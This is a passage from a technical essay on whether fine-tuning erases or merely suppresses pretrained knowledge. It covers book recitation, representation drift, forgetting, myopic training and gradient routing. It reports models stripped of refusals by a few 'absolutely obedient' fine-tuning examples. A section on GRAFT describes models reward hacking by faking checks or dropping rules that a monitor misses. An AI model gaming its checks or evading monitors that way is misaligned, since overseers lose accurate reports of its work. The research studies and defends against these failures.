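Commercial models are far larger, and researchers can't inspect most of them. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1, which refuse to recite long passages of copyrighted work on request. They fine-tuned the models to expand plot summaries into full passages, using only Haruki Murakami's novels, and then gave them summaries of books by 32 other authors. They sampled 100 passages for each summary and counted a word of the book as recovered if it was part of a run of at least five words that matched a sampled passage.

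Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o reproduced about 7% of a book on average, with no run longer than 26 words. After fine-tuning on Murakami, the average across all models and books was about 49%, and some runs exceeded 460 words. The recitation was less fluent than a reader might infer from that average, since about three quarters of the reproduced words were in runs of five to nine words. But for *Coraline*, GPT-4o's runs of more than 50 words covered 69% of the book.

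Fine-tuning on Murakami's novels cannot have taught a model the wording of *Coraline*, so the text must already have been in the weights. Training on the task alone was not enough to make the models reproduce it. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned on machine-written stories instead, the models reproduced almost no long passages, whereas Virginia Woolf's public-domain novels worked about as well as Murakami's. The most likely reason is that the pretraining data included Woolf's novels but not the machine-written stories.

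Meta published the weights of Llama-3.1-405B from before and after instruction tuning, so the same measurement is possible at each stage. The pretrained model recovered up to 92% of a book. Instruction tuning reduced the figure to between 10.5% and 24.5%, and fine-tuning on Murakami raised it again to between 49.7% and 80.3%, so instruction tuning had suppressed much of the text without removing it. The remaining gap could be real loss, or it could be text that the model still stores but this fine-tuning did not recover.

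### Measuring representation drift

A model can keep a computation while changing the way it encodes the information involved. Put a layer's activations in a table X, with a row for each example and a column for each neuron, and let the next layer multiply them by weights W. For any invertible matrix A,

XW = (XA)(A⁻¹W)

so a network can transform all of these activations by A, apply the inverse to the next layer's weights, and compute exactly the same thing. A rotation, which can defeat a probe fitted to the old activations, is one such transformation.

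Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, asked which of these transformations a measure of similarity ought to ignore. They chose rotation and uniform rescaling, but not stretching some directions more than others, partly because stretching affects how gradient descent proceeds. Their measure, linear centred kernel alignment (CKA), is now a common way to compare a base model with its fine-tuned descendants:

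CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

X and Y hold the two models' activations on the same examples, with each column's mean subtracted. The superscript T swaps rows and columns, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. A value of 1 means the representations match up to rotation and scale, and 0 means no neuron in one model correlates with any neuron in the other.

Neither a high nor a low CKA value shows whether a computation has survived. Stretching one of two uncorrelated neurons of equal variance tenfold lowers CKA to 0.71, although the next layer could divide that neuron's output by ten and lose nothing. If the neurons instead have variances of 100 and 1, deleting the weaker one leaves CKA above 0.9999, although whatever only that neuron encoded is gone. The directions with the most variance dominate CKA, and a rarely used piece of knowledge may contribute very little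 variance.

Subject to that caution, comparisons of base and fine-tuned models show that drift is uneven. *SliceFine* (2025) reports high CKA up to the final layer after fine-tuning on paraphrase recognition, but larger drift in the upper layers after fine-tuning on sentiment or grammaticality. *One Model to Translate Them All?* (2026) compares models fine-tuned for translation with different languages. These models processed source text similarly, with CKA often above 0.95 even at layer 36, but diverged in producing the target text, where CKA fell below 0.20 in some cases.

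The training method also matters. Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) found in *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* that fine-tuning on example answers shifted both behaviour and internal representations substantially more than reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers did.

In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) found that the components important to a fine-tuned model's answers clustered in particular layers, but these were largely unrelated to the layers that had changed most. They tested four models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama-2-7B, on sentiment, translation and question answering. To measure change, they compared each layer's attention patterns before and after fine-tuning, and how well its activations predicted the answer. They estimated which connections the fine-tuned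 model relied on by corrupting the input and tracing the effect on the answer.

Earlier circuit studies, summarised by Li and colleagues, suggest that fine-tuning reuses existing structure. In one, it strengthened a mechanism the model already had for tracking objects in a text. In another, on mathematics, it mostly rearranged the connections between components and seldom added or removed components. These changes are less contained than a wrapper at the end of an intact network, so knowing which layers changed is a poor guide to where a computation was lost.

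Heavy drift from the base model may still be a weak sign of worse performance. *Every Part Has Its Role* (2026) reports that further-trained versions of Llama-3-8B whose final layers had drifted more tended to predict unseen text slightly worse, but the correlation was only 0.35.

### When fine-tuning does real damage

Catastrophic forgetting is the sharp loss of earlier abilities when a network trains on something new. Researchers have documented it since the 1980s, and longer pretraining doesn't necessarily protect against it. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned successive checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model of about a billion parameters. The base model improved throughout pretraining, but after instruction tuning, the checkpoint pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did up to 3% worse at following instructions than the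 one pretrained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2% worse on several standard tests. It performed about as well as a checkpoint pretrained on half as much text.

The public checkpoints came from a single run with a falling learning rate, which might have explained the difference. Springer and colleagues therefore pretrained their own models of 15 to 90 million parameters and lowered the learning rate to zero at the end of every run. With longer pretraining, the loss still rose more when they added a fixed amount of random noise to the weights or fine-tuned at a fixed learning rate.

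A two-layer linear network shows how this can happen. Such a network learns its strongest features first. Learning a further feature of strength σ lowers the loss by σ². But the feature needs larger weights, and these amplify any noise in the weights they multiply. If each layer is a d × d matrix and the noise has variance γ², the extra cost is 2dγ²σ. The loss after adding noise therefore changes by

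σ(2dγ² − σ)

which is an increase whenever σ is below 2dγ². With d = 100 and γ = 0.05, the threshold is 0.5. A feature of strength 0.4 would lower the loss by 0.16 in the undisturbed network but cost 0.20 once the noise arrived. Long enough pretraining eventually reaches features this weak.

Springer and colleagues did not see the decline in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens, and they do not know whether it would appear later. A lower learning rate can delay the damage, but the model sometimes learns the new task less well. In *SFT Doesn’t Always Hurt General Capabilities*, however, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that a lower rate could avoid much of the loss in general ability with comparable results on the new task. None of the methods they tested avoided the loss completely.

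Ordinary post-training seems to do less harm than the literature on forgetting would suggest. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, compared nearly 30 pairs of models, before and after a stage of training, on about 100 sets of questions. They counted individual questions because averages hide losses. If a model's accuracy falls from 70% to 64%, it may have lost 12% of the answers and gained another 6%. They also subtracted the losses that lucky guesses would produce. For questions with k options, that correction is

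(1 − accuracy before) ÷ (k − 1) × (1 − accuracy after)

With four options, the example gives 0.30 ÷ 3 × 0.36, or 3.6%, which leaves 8.4% of the questions as forgotten.

By this measure, instruction tuning caused low to moderate forgetting, which was highest on questions about culture and factual knowledge. Training base models to reason gave broadly similar results, along with large gains in mathematics and logic. Larger models usually forgot less. "Moderate" here means that the model lost 10% to 20% of the questions, which is small only compared with the collapses that other studies report.

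Some of the worst scores also reflected the format of the answers more than the models' knowledge. Models trained narrowly on code sometimes put the right answer inside a Python program, or gave a number when the question asked for the letter of an option. Harmon and colleagues warn that a low score may reflect a failure to elicit knowledge the model still has.

### How quickly forgotten abilities return

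Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, used invented biographies to test whether fine-tuning erases facts or only stops the model from producing them. They pretrained a model on 100,000 fictitious people, fine-tuned it to answer questions about them, and then fine-tuned it on 20,000 new people. Within 150 updates, accuracy on the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. They then took checkpoints from throughout the run, retrained each for one pass on half of the old questions, and tested it on the other half. One person's birthday can't be inferred from another's, so retraining could not supply the missing answers. After retraining, the checkpoint from update 150 scored nearly 100%, and the one from the end of the run, after more than 60,000 updates, still scored 96%.

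So the model still had the facts but no longer produced them in answer to that kind of question. The initial learning rate in fine-tuning was only 1/200 of the one in pretraining, and a higher rate might have done more damage.

Models sometimes recover forgotten facts without retraining on them. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small transformers on facts about new invented people, whose cities, employers and other attributes were drawn from only half of the possible values. Recall of older facts with values in the other half collapsed, then partly recovered while training continued on the new facts alone, before slowly declining.

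They explain the collapse with a simplified model in which the internal representations of any two subjects overlap by an amount α. Training on n new facts pushes the representation of every old fact in a common direction, at a speed of about

α × (average error on the new facts)

By contrast, a new fact's own error has a weight of only 1/n in that fact's representation. With α = 0.5 and 10,000 new facts, the shared push has 5,000 times that weight. All the old facts move together towards the new answers, so the model stops giving the old answers, but the differences between the old facts survive.

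The recovery depends on normalization, a standard step in transformers that rescales each activation vector to a fixed length. A large common shift accounts for most of that length. Once the model has learned the new facts one by one, the shift makes them harder to tell apart, and training reverses it. The slow decline comes instead from small changes specific to each fact, which keep accumulating.

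Palit and colleagues saw the same pattern when they taught OLMo 2 1B, an ordinary pretrained model, facts about invented people. When they taught it about real products and their manufacturers instead, recall of the old facts never recovered on its own. In both cases, subtracting the single largest direction of change from each weight matrix restored most of the old facts, while subtracting a random direction of the same size had no effect. By that test, even the decline that looked permanent was mostly suppression of the old facts.

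### Untargeted damage and targeted removal

Ordinary fine-tuning does this damage without targeting any particular knowledge. The damage depends on the learning rate, on what the new examples have in common, and, if the linear model applies here, on how weakly pretraining established a feature. But a developer who wants to remove a body of knowledge needs a complete loss in that area and almost none in neighboring ones. If a model's biology score falls by ten points during constrained training and its history score falls by nine, the constraint has probably had very little effect specific to biology.

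The fair comparison for the constrained model is a copy trained on neutral material with the same learning rate and number of updates. Counting individual questions, as Harmon and colleagues do, shows how many biology answers the constrained model lost beyond those the copy lost. The knowledge behind those additional lost answers may only be suppressed, so a relearning test is still needed.

Ordinary fine-tuning often undoes earlier fine-tuning more easily than it undoes pretraining. Llama-2-7B-Chat initially refused every harmful request in a standard test. Zheng and colleagues trained it for ten passes over ten examples that cast it as an absolutely obedient assistant, and it stopped refusing any of them. Ten passes over ten harmful requests paired with refusals brought its refusal rate back to about 99%. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-405B on Murakami's novels likewise undid much of its instruction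 tuning, but the model could still recite text from other writers' books that it had learned in pretraining. When a constraint works by adding a small change to pretrained structure, later fine-tuning may well remove the constraint before it removes the structure.

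## Masking gradients after pretraining

Some developers want pretrained structure to survive fine-tuning. The simplest way to protect it is to mask the gradient for whole layers, which freezes them. Zheng and colleagues tried this with the ten examples that had turned Llama-2-7B-Chat into an absolutely obedient assistant. The model complied with 99.8% of harmful requests with no layers frozen, 79.6% with the bottom three frozen, and 1.15% with the bottom six frozen.

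Freezing some of a model's weights does not guarantee that its behavior stays the same. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on a hundred harmful examples nearly eliminated refusals even with the lower layers frozen, because the layers above them changed instead.

Small added adapters also leave the old weights alone. The most common kind is LoRA, which *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) describes in detail. The pretrained matrix W stays frozen, and training adjusts two thin matrices, A and B, so that the layer uses

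W + AB

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns and A has 16 columns, training adjusts about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Subtracting AB gives back the original model exactly.

A model with an adapter can still lose abilities. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024), models fine-tuned on programming instructions scored 0.509 on tests of earlier abilities with LoRA and 0.414 with full fine-tuning. But *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) found settings in which LoRA forgot more than full fine-tuning. Whatever a LoRA model forgets is only suppressed, though, because W has not changed.

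A mask can also block the gradient partway through the network. *Rethinking Local Learning* (2026) blocks it halfway up the model during fine-tuning, so the task loss trains only the upper half, while the lower half learns to reconstruct features. Myopic training blocks the gradient between tokens instead of between layers. It is the most informative case here because every weight can still change, and only the training signal for certain features is removed.

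### The gradient between tokens

At each token, every layer of a transformer produces a list of activations called a hidden state. Through attention, the computation at later tokens can use the hidden states of earlier ones, but not the reverse. So if storing information at token 5 would improve the prediction at token 9, ordinary training adjusts the weights to store it, even if it doesn't help predict token 6.

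Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) call this pre-caching in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* Earlier hidden states may instead be useful because the features that best predict the next token also happen to help with later ones, an explanation they call "breadcrumbs".

To separate the two, suppose that each position i has its own copy of the weights, θᵢ, and let ℓⱼ be the loss at position j. The full gradient is then a sum over pairs of positions:

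∇ℓ = Σᵢ Σ_{j ≥ i} ∂ℓⱼ/∂θᵢ

The diagonal terms (j = i) give the effect of each token's computation on its own prediction, and the off-diagonal terms (j > i) give its effect on later predictions. Wu and colleagues used sequences of 64 tokens, which each have 64 diagonal terms and 2,016 off-diagonal ones. Myopic training drops all the off-diagonal terms, which removes the incentive to pre-cache.

Each token reads a copy of the earlier hidden states that blocks gradients. The copy has the same values, so the model can still use any information in them. The weights that read the copy also keep learning, because Wu and colleagues count them as part of the later token's computation. The only gradient removed is the one that would have passed through the earlier states to the weights that computed them.

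Wu and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, this procedure converges to a myopic solution, in which no change to the current token's computation would improve the current predictions, given the past. Two of the conditions are that the loss is strongly convex, which means it has a single lowest point, and, roughly, that it depends more on the current token's copy of the weights than on earlier copies. Under these conditions, each update brings any two sets of starting weights closer together, so a pretrained model and a random one would end up identical. A late constraint would then be as effective as an early one. But the theorem assumes there is only one solution, while real networks have many equally good ones, as in the redundant case of the two-weight example, and the one they reach depends on where they started.

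### Myopic training from the start

The clearest evidence that myopic training prevents pre-caching comes from an artificial task. At each position n, the model receives a random number xₙ and a coin flip zₙ, which is 1 with probability p. If zₙ is 0, it has to output xₙ. If zₙ is 1, it has to output

sin(10xₙ₋₁) + sin(10xₙ₋₂) + … + sin(10xₙ₋₁₀)

The easy way to do this is to compute sin(10xₙ) as soon as xₙ arrives, even though that position doesn't need it, and add up the stored values later. Wu and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on 30 million sequences. At p = 0.3, the normally trained model reached a loss of 0.0030 (scaled by p), while the myopic one reached only 1.03, compared with 1.26 for a model that always outputs zero.

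Linear probes detected sin(10xₙ) in the normal model after the first layer, at the position where xₙ appeared. The myopic model instead seemed to compute all ten sines at once, but only crudely. Normal training produced pre-caching even at p = 0.01, when about 90% of the stored values are never used. At that setting, the normal model's loss was 0.096 and the myopic model's was 1.10.

Longer training would probably not have helped. One of the researchers, quoted in *Distillation of ‘Do language models plan for future tokens’* (2024), said the myopic model's loss stayed flat for the entire run.

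The difference was much smaller on ordinary text. Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2, a model with 124 million parameters, from random weights on 4.6 million short sequences. The loss was 3.28 with normal training and 3.40 with myopic training, which means the myopic model gave the right token about 11% less probability on average. A version that could not read earlier tokens had a loss of 5.33, so the myopic model got most of the benefit of context. The myopic model was better than the normal model at the start of a text and fell behind as the text went on.

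Multiplication depended more on pre-caching. In one test, models multiplied numbers of up to five digits, padded with zeros to either five or ten places. On pairs of five-digit numbers, the myopic model got 39% right with the shorter padding and 5% with the longer. The normal model did better with the longer padding than with the shorter, getting 99% right. It probably used the extra zeros as places to compute, which myopic training gives a model no incentive to learn.

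Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, studied which features fail to form. In one of their tasks, the model is given ten random tokens and must then predict the token that most often followed the letter A. A two-layer circuit can solve this task. The first layer marks each token that comes right after an A, and the second counts the marked tokens. The marks don't help predict the random tokens themselves, so only an off-diagonal gradient can directly train the first layer to make them. Normally trained models reached 99% accuracy and myopic ones 76%.

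They also trained small four-layer models on TinyStories, where the loss was 2.53 with normal training and 3.29 with myopic training. This gap is more than six times the one in GPT-2, although these models were far smaller. Their runs lasted only 1,000 updates, compared with about 9,000 for GPT-2, so part of the gap may be due to slower learning. Probes predicted parts of speech and grammatical relations about equally well from both kinds of model. Pre-caching seemed to matter more for how far into the original story a token came, which is a less local property.

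Myopic training does not prevent every feature that is useless for the next prediction, because a transformer uses the same weights at every position. A feature that is useful at one token may also appear at tokens where it isn't. Rofin and colleagues call this circuit sharing. In a simpler version of their task, where the model only had to find the most common token so far, myopic models still succeeded.

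### Myopic training from pretrained checkpoints

All of these myopic models started from random weights, so the experiments show the constraint preventing structure from forming. Wu and colleagues also ran an experiment closer to imposing the constraint after pretraining. They took pretrained checkpoints of Pythia, a family of open language models, in eight sizes from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and trained one copy of each normally and another myopically on the same 10 million sequences of 64 tokens. They started from pretrained checkpoints because this was too little data to pretrain the larger models from scratch.

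The paper gives the resulting losses only as a graph. From the 70-million-parameter model upwards, the gap in loss between myopic and normal training widened with size, and Wu and colleagues conclude that pre-caching matters more in larger models. That may be right, but the appendix contains no probe for pre-cached features in these models and no relearning test, so the experiment can't show whether the features built in pretraining were still there at the end.

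If the gap for one of these models is close to zero, pretraining may never have produced much pre-caching, or it may have produced a great deal, all of which survived. The loss would be the same in both cases. Pre-caching can survive because myopic training doesn't stop later tokens from reading what earlier ones store. This ambiguity mostly disappears when a model is trained myopically from the start, because it has no earlier pre-caching to keep.

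A large gap is also hard to interpret. The model may have dropped its pre-cached features to make room for others that help with the current token. Or training may have changed the earlier hidden states in ways that later tokens could not use, with no gradient to correct the change. In the second case, much of the old computation might remain in the weights and recover quickly.

Myopic fine-tuning may or may not push against a feature, depending on whether storing the feature for later makes the current prediction worse. If pretraining has converged, the full gradient is zero, but its diagonal and off-diagonal terms may be cancelling each other. When storing the feature makes the current prediction slightly worse, the diagonal terms push to shrink it and the off-diagonal terms counteract them, so dropping the off-diagonal terms leaves a push to shrink the feature. When storing it doesn't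 make the current prediction worse, neither part pushes, and the feature should stay. Actual pretraining stops well short of this balance. Wu and colleagues found that the diagonal part of the gradient was larger than the off-diagonal part throughout the training of Pythia-410M.

They also estimated how much accuracy on the current token GPT-2 loses by storing information for later ones. They trained a second model that took all its earlier hidden states from a frozen, normally trained GPT-2, so it never had to store anything for later. Its loss was 3.26, compared with 3.28 for the normal model. They call this difference of 0.02 the local myopia bonus.

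I infer from this that myopic fine-tuning would put little pressure on GPT-2 to remove its pre-cached features, because replacing them would bring so little benefit. Wu and colleagues did not test this. The bonus is also an average, so keeping a few of the features could do much more harm than it suggests, and it may well be larger in larger models. Even without any such pressure, noise and weight decay could gradually weaken the features.

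### An experiment that would settle it

The artificial task would be a good starting point because we know exactly what the model stores. An experimenter could train the two-layer model normally until its loss reached 0.0030, then switch to myopic training for at least as long. At intervals, they would fit a fresh probe for sin(10xₙ) after the first layer. The probe couldn't read sin(10xₙ) directly from the input, since its correlation with xₙ is below 10⁻²⁰.

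One control should be a copy of the pretrained model that continues training normally. The other, the naive model, should be trained myopically from the start. At the end, the experimenter would restore the off-diagonal gradient in both myopic models and count the updates each needed to reach a low loss.

If the loss stays near 0.003 and the probe keeps working, myopic training has preserved the stored feature. If the loss rises towards 1, the probe fails, and relearning takes as long as it does for the naive model, then myopic training has removed the feature. A high loss followed by fast relearning would mean that the training suppressed the feature without removing it. I expect the feature to survive, because the model has 512 neurons in each layer and little else to use them for.

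Weight decay could confound the result. At the settings Wu and colleagues used, a weight that receives no gradient shrinks by at most one part in 100,000 per update, so it takes at least 69,000 updates to halve. Their run lasted about 59,000 updates. A feature could therefore look permanent just because the test was too short for decay to erase it, so the experiment is worth running with much stronger decay and with none.

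The same design would work for GPT-2, with the myopic model that scored 3.40 as the naive control. But nobody has a list of the pre-cached features, so it is hard to know which ones to probe. To trace where a feature came from, Rofin and colleagues had to train each model twice, with the same random seed and data order. They used the first run to find the direction that encoded the feature, and the second to measure how much each part of the gradient had contributed to it. Few people could afford to train a large model twice.

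For a finished model, they use a cheaper measure. They delete a feature at one token and record how much each later prediction changes:

Q = total change in the predictions after the next one ÷ change in the next prediction

A high Q means the feature now matters mainly to later tokens. Among 14,565 features of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, those with very high or very low Q were disproportionately related to code and formal structure. But Q describes the model only near its final weights. A feature with a high Q could have arisen through circuit sharing, and one that began as pre-caching might since have become useful for the next token.

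Q would still be a better basis for choosing features than whether they predict future tokens. Rofin and colleagues trained linear maps to predict tokens several places ahead, and features with a high Q contributed less to these maps than others. I would therefore choose some features with high Q and some with low Q, and follow them through normal and myopic fine-tuning. If a feature faded equally in both, I couldn't attribute the fading to the mask.

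### Choosing where new learning goes

Myopic training applies the same mask to every example. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler et al., 2024) lets the mask depend on the example, so the developer can choose which weights learn from which data. For text about viruses, the mask might be 1 for a small group of neurons and 0 elsewhere. If knowledge about viruses collects in those neurons, the developer can later delete them.

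Cloud and colleagues tested this on a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. They wanted the model to forget stories that mentioned forests, trees or woodland, which made up about a fifth of the set. They added extra neurons, trained the model from scratch while directing the gradients from selected words in those stories to the new neurons, and then deleted those neurons. A short round of training on the other stories repaired some of the general damage from the deletion.

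They compared the result with a model trained without the forest stories, and with RMU applied to an ordinary model. When every forest story was labelled, the filtered model was the hardest to retrain. Retraining on 64 forest stories undid most of RMU's effect, and routing was about as robust as RMU once they had corrected for its general loss of performance. Routing did better than filtering when some of the forest stories had no label. Filtering leaves unlabelled stories in the training data, so the model learns from them. With routing, the new neurons may already contain the relevant features and absorb much of what the rest of the network would otherwise learn from those stories.

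In a model with 0.7 billion parameters, researchers directed the learning from 20 virology-related tokens, such as "virus" and "DNA", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. After they deleted those neurons, briefly repaired the model and retrained it on two documents from a biology test set, its loss on that set was still 0.182 higher than originally, compared with 0.032 higher on general text. The difference remained when they excluded the 20 tokens from the calculation, so the model had lost more than the ability to predict those tokens.

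Both experiments depended on routing the data from the beginning, and Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) also route data throughout pretraining in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. When a developer adds routing to a finished model, the model's knowledge is already spread through its weights. The mask controls where new updates go, but it cannot move old knowledge into the part the developer plans to delete.

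### Keeping reward hacking out of a pretrained model

Routing can still control what a pretrained model learns next. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward. This can teach reward hacking, earning the reward in a way the developer did not intend. The developer can penalise hacks that a monitor detects, but the model may then learn hacks that the monitor misses.

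Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, use the monitor to direct the updates instead. Their method, GRAFT, works as follows:

1. Freeze the base model and add two small groups of neurons to every layer, a "retain" adapter and a "forget" adapter. Their output weights start at zero, so at first they change nothing.
2. Let the model attempt the tasks with both adapters switched on, and give it the usual reward, whatever the monitor finds.
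3. If the monitor flags an attempt as a hack, update only the forget adapter, with the gradient doubled. Otherwise update both adapters.
4. Alongside this, train the retain adapter by itself on separate tasks that offer no opportunity to hack.
5. Delete the forget adapter.

The main test used Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. The model had to combine given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equalled a target, and it returned both its solution and the program that checked it. It could therefore cheat by making the check always pass, by removing the rule that each number be used once, or by substituting an easier problem. The monitor caught only the first of these.

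After a first round of fine-tuning and before reinforcement learning, the model hacked on 4.7% of attempts. When training penalized every hack the monitor caught, the model stopped faking the check but removed the rule about the numbers on about 26% of attempts. A developer who saw only the monitor's reports might have thought it had stopped cheating. With GRAFT, the model faked the check on up to 38% of attempts while both adapters were on, and deleting the forget adapter reduced all hacking to nearly zero. Its solve rate was also about 16 percentage points higher than the base model's in a version of the task that ruled out cheating.

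The routing was essential. When Ward and colleagues updated both adapters on every attempt and then deleted one, the model still hacked on about 22% of attempts, because the remaining adapter had learned to hack too.

The design of the adapters also matters. Ward and colleagues got weaker separation with LoRA, which they explain with a limiting case. If two adapters add matrices Δ₁ and Δ₂ to the same weights, the layer uses W + Δ₁ + Δ₂, and both matrices receive the same gradient on every unflagged attempt. The two weights in the redundant example had the same problem. Adapters made of separate neurons have their own inputs and outputs, so they can learn different things.

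### Prevention in the adapter, old habits in the base

This is good evidence that a mask imposed after pretraining can prevent a new habit from forming in the part of the model that the developer keeps. It is less clear how GRAFT kept out the hacks that the monitor couldn't detect. In the arithmetic task, they never became common, probably because faking the check already earned the full reward, so there was little to gain from further exploration. In other tasks, hacks that the monitor missed occurred throughout training, and the forget adapter may have absorbed some of what the model learned from them.

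The method can also fail. In one of six small test environments, a GRAFT-trained model hacked about 60% of the time when the hacks the monitor could detect were swapped with those it could not. In others, the model learned the intended task less well than with a reward penalty. Developers also need labelled examples of the behaviour they want to route. *Can steering vectors drive gradient routing?* tests a version that gives the two adapters different starting weights instead of using labels, but it suppressed only about 63% of hacking.

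Habits already in the base model are a separate problem. Ward and colleagues took the models trained on the arithmetic task and tested them in two other programming environments. The table shows the share of attempts that involved any kind of hack, except for the 38% figure, which counts only faked checks.

| Environment | Base model | Both adapters on | Forget adapter deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
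| Arithmetic | 4.7% | up to 38% | 1.6% |
| LeetCode, modified to allow hacks | 11.5% | 39.6% | 9.9% |
| HumanEval, modified to allow hacks | 1.4% | 8.7% | 1.2% |

In the two programming environments, deleting the forget adapter returned the hacking rate to roughly that of the base model. In the arithmetic task, the rate fell below the original 4.7%. But the base weights never changed, so whatever produced the original hacking must still be in them. The retain adapter suppressed it, perhaps by making honest solutions easier to find, and deleting that adapter too would restore the original model.

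In a larger experiment, Ward and colleagues used GRAFT to fine-tune Qwen3-32B on recorded programming sessions, half of which contained hacks. They told both the original model and the GRAFT-trained model to cheat on 99 new tasks. The original cheated about 30% of the time and the GRAFT-trained model never did, although this was a single training run. The base weights were again frozen, so they retained the ability to cheat on request.

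Before relying on such a mask, a developer should measure the unwanted behaviour with both adapters switched off. Any that remains was learned before masking began, and removing it requires changing the frozen weights.

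## Adding penalties after pretraining

A penalty can push pretrained weights in a particular direction, while a gradient mask can only keep them from changing. Some penalties keep a model close to its starting point, which protects the structure formed during pretraining. Others penalize that structure itself and gradually reduce it. Applying both kinds at once may partly cancel their effects.

### Penalties that hold a model in place

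The simplest anchor charges for distance from the pretrained weights, w₀:

½α‖w − w₀‖²

The penalty pulls each weight back towards its old value w₀ with a force of α(w − w₀), which grows as the weight moves away. Elastic weight consolidation refines this by setting a separate α for each weight, according to how much the old outputs depend on that weight.

How well the anchor preserves a weight depends on how strongly the new task's gradient moves it, so a weak anchor mainly protects weights that have little effect on the new task's loss. In the independent case of the two-weight example, pretraining ends at (1, 1). If the target then changes to x₁ alone, ordinary fine-tuning takes w₂ to 0. With the anchor, w₂ stops at α/(1 + α), which is 0.5 for α = 1 but only about 0.01 for α = 0.01.

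Another kind of anchor compares outputs instead of weights. Let p₀ be the old model's probability for a possible next token and p the new model's. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, multiplied by a strength β and summed over all possible tokens:

β Σ p₀ log(p₀ / p)

The divergence is zero when the two models agree. If the old model gave two tokens a probability of 0.5 each and the new one gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is about 0.51.

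A KL penalty preserves behaviour on the text used to compute it, but the structure behind that behaviour can still change. In the redundant case, any two weights that add up to 1 give the same output. A model can therefore move from (0.5, 0.5) to (1, 0), losing its second pathway, without increasing the KL penalty. The anchor on the weights would add 0.25α to the loss for the same move.

### Penalties that charge for structure

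Reward penalties against reward hacking penalize a model's behavior, while weight decay and sparsity penalties penalize its weights. Weight decay, ½λ‖w‖², pulls less on a weight as it shrinks. The L1 penalty, λΣ|w|, pulls equally hard on weights of every size and can reduce them to zero. In the redundant case, an L1 penalty applied to w₂ alone with λ = 0.01 would reduce w₂ to zero in about 100 time units, whereas weight decay of the same strength only halves it every 139.

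The L0 penalty charges λ for each weight that isn't zero. The three penalties differ most when they apply to both weights of the redundant pair:

| Penalty on both weights | Cost at (0.5, 0.5) | Cost at (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | 0.25λ | 0.5λ |
| L1 | λ | λ |
| L0 | 2λ | λ |

The L1 penalty is the same for both arrangements, and only the L0 penalty is lower without the duplicate. Gradient descent can't minimize L0 directly, because L0 counts the non-zero weights and a tiny change in a weight almost never changes that count. Researchers get around this by using random gates or by setting the smallest weights to zero after each update.

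An anchor on the weights can keep a structural penalty from taking full effect. If a developer applies weight decay to w₂ alone and anchors both weights with the same small strength, w₂ settles at about a third instead of falling to zero. A KL anchor would not prevent w₂ from reaching zero.

### Weight decay that starts late

The best-known experiments on the timing of penalties suggest that a penalty added late has little effect. Golatkar and colleagues trained two image classifiers, ResNet-18 and All-CNN, on small labelled photographs from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Most runs lasted 200 epochs, or passes through the training images. They switched weight decay on partway through, switched it off partway through, or applied it only during a 50-epoch window.

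When weight decay started at epoch 50 instead of at the beginning, ResNet-18's error on new CIFAR-10 images rose from about 5% to 7%, even though both runs ended with the same penalty. Stopping weight decay after epoch 100 did not measurably increase the error. Compared with no weight decay, applying it from epoch 0 to 50 improved accuracy by 1.92 percentage points, from 25 to 75 by 1.39, and from 50 to 100 by only 0.24.

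The late penalty still changed the weights, so they had not become fixed. Smaller final weights didn't explain the benefit either, since the network with the earliest window ended up with larger weights than the one whose window began at epoch 25, and was more accurate. Golatkar and colleagues conclude that weight decay works by steering early training towards a region with many good solutions, and that it then matters little which of them the network reaches.

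Timing mattered less for data augmentation, which in these experiments meant randomly cropping and mirroring the training images. Augmenting the images during only one window of training had a similar effect whenever the window occurred, though the effect was somewhat larger in the middle of training.

The falling learning rate complicates the result for weight decay. It dropped by 3% every epoch, which weakened the penalty along with the rest of the gradient. At the ResNet-18 settings, a weight with no other gradient would shrink to about 24% of its size if weight decay began at epoch 50, but only to 74% if it began at epoch 100 and 94% at epoch 150. The later penalties were therefore too weak to remove even an unused weight. Golatkar and colleagues saw a similar pattern when the learning rate fell in steps every 60 epochs. Their test with a constant rate was inconclusive because the networks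 didn't converge.

### Critical learning periods

Golatkar and colleagues compare their result to a critical learning period, a time early in development when a temporary disturbance has a permanent effect. In the classic example, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found in the 1960s that kittens with one eye covered early in life permanently lost vision in that eye. The usual explanation, that the brain becomes chemically less able to change with age, can't apply to an artificial network.

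Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2023), in *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks*, reproduced the effect with two parallel pathways whose outputs add up. Each pathway is just a stack of weight matrices. If its layers are equally strong, a feature of strength s in a pathway with D layers grows at a rate proportional to

s^(2 − 2/D) × remaining error

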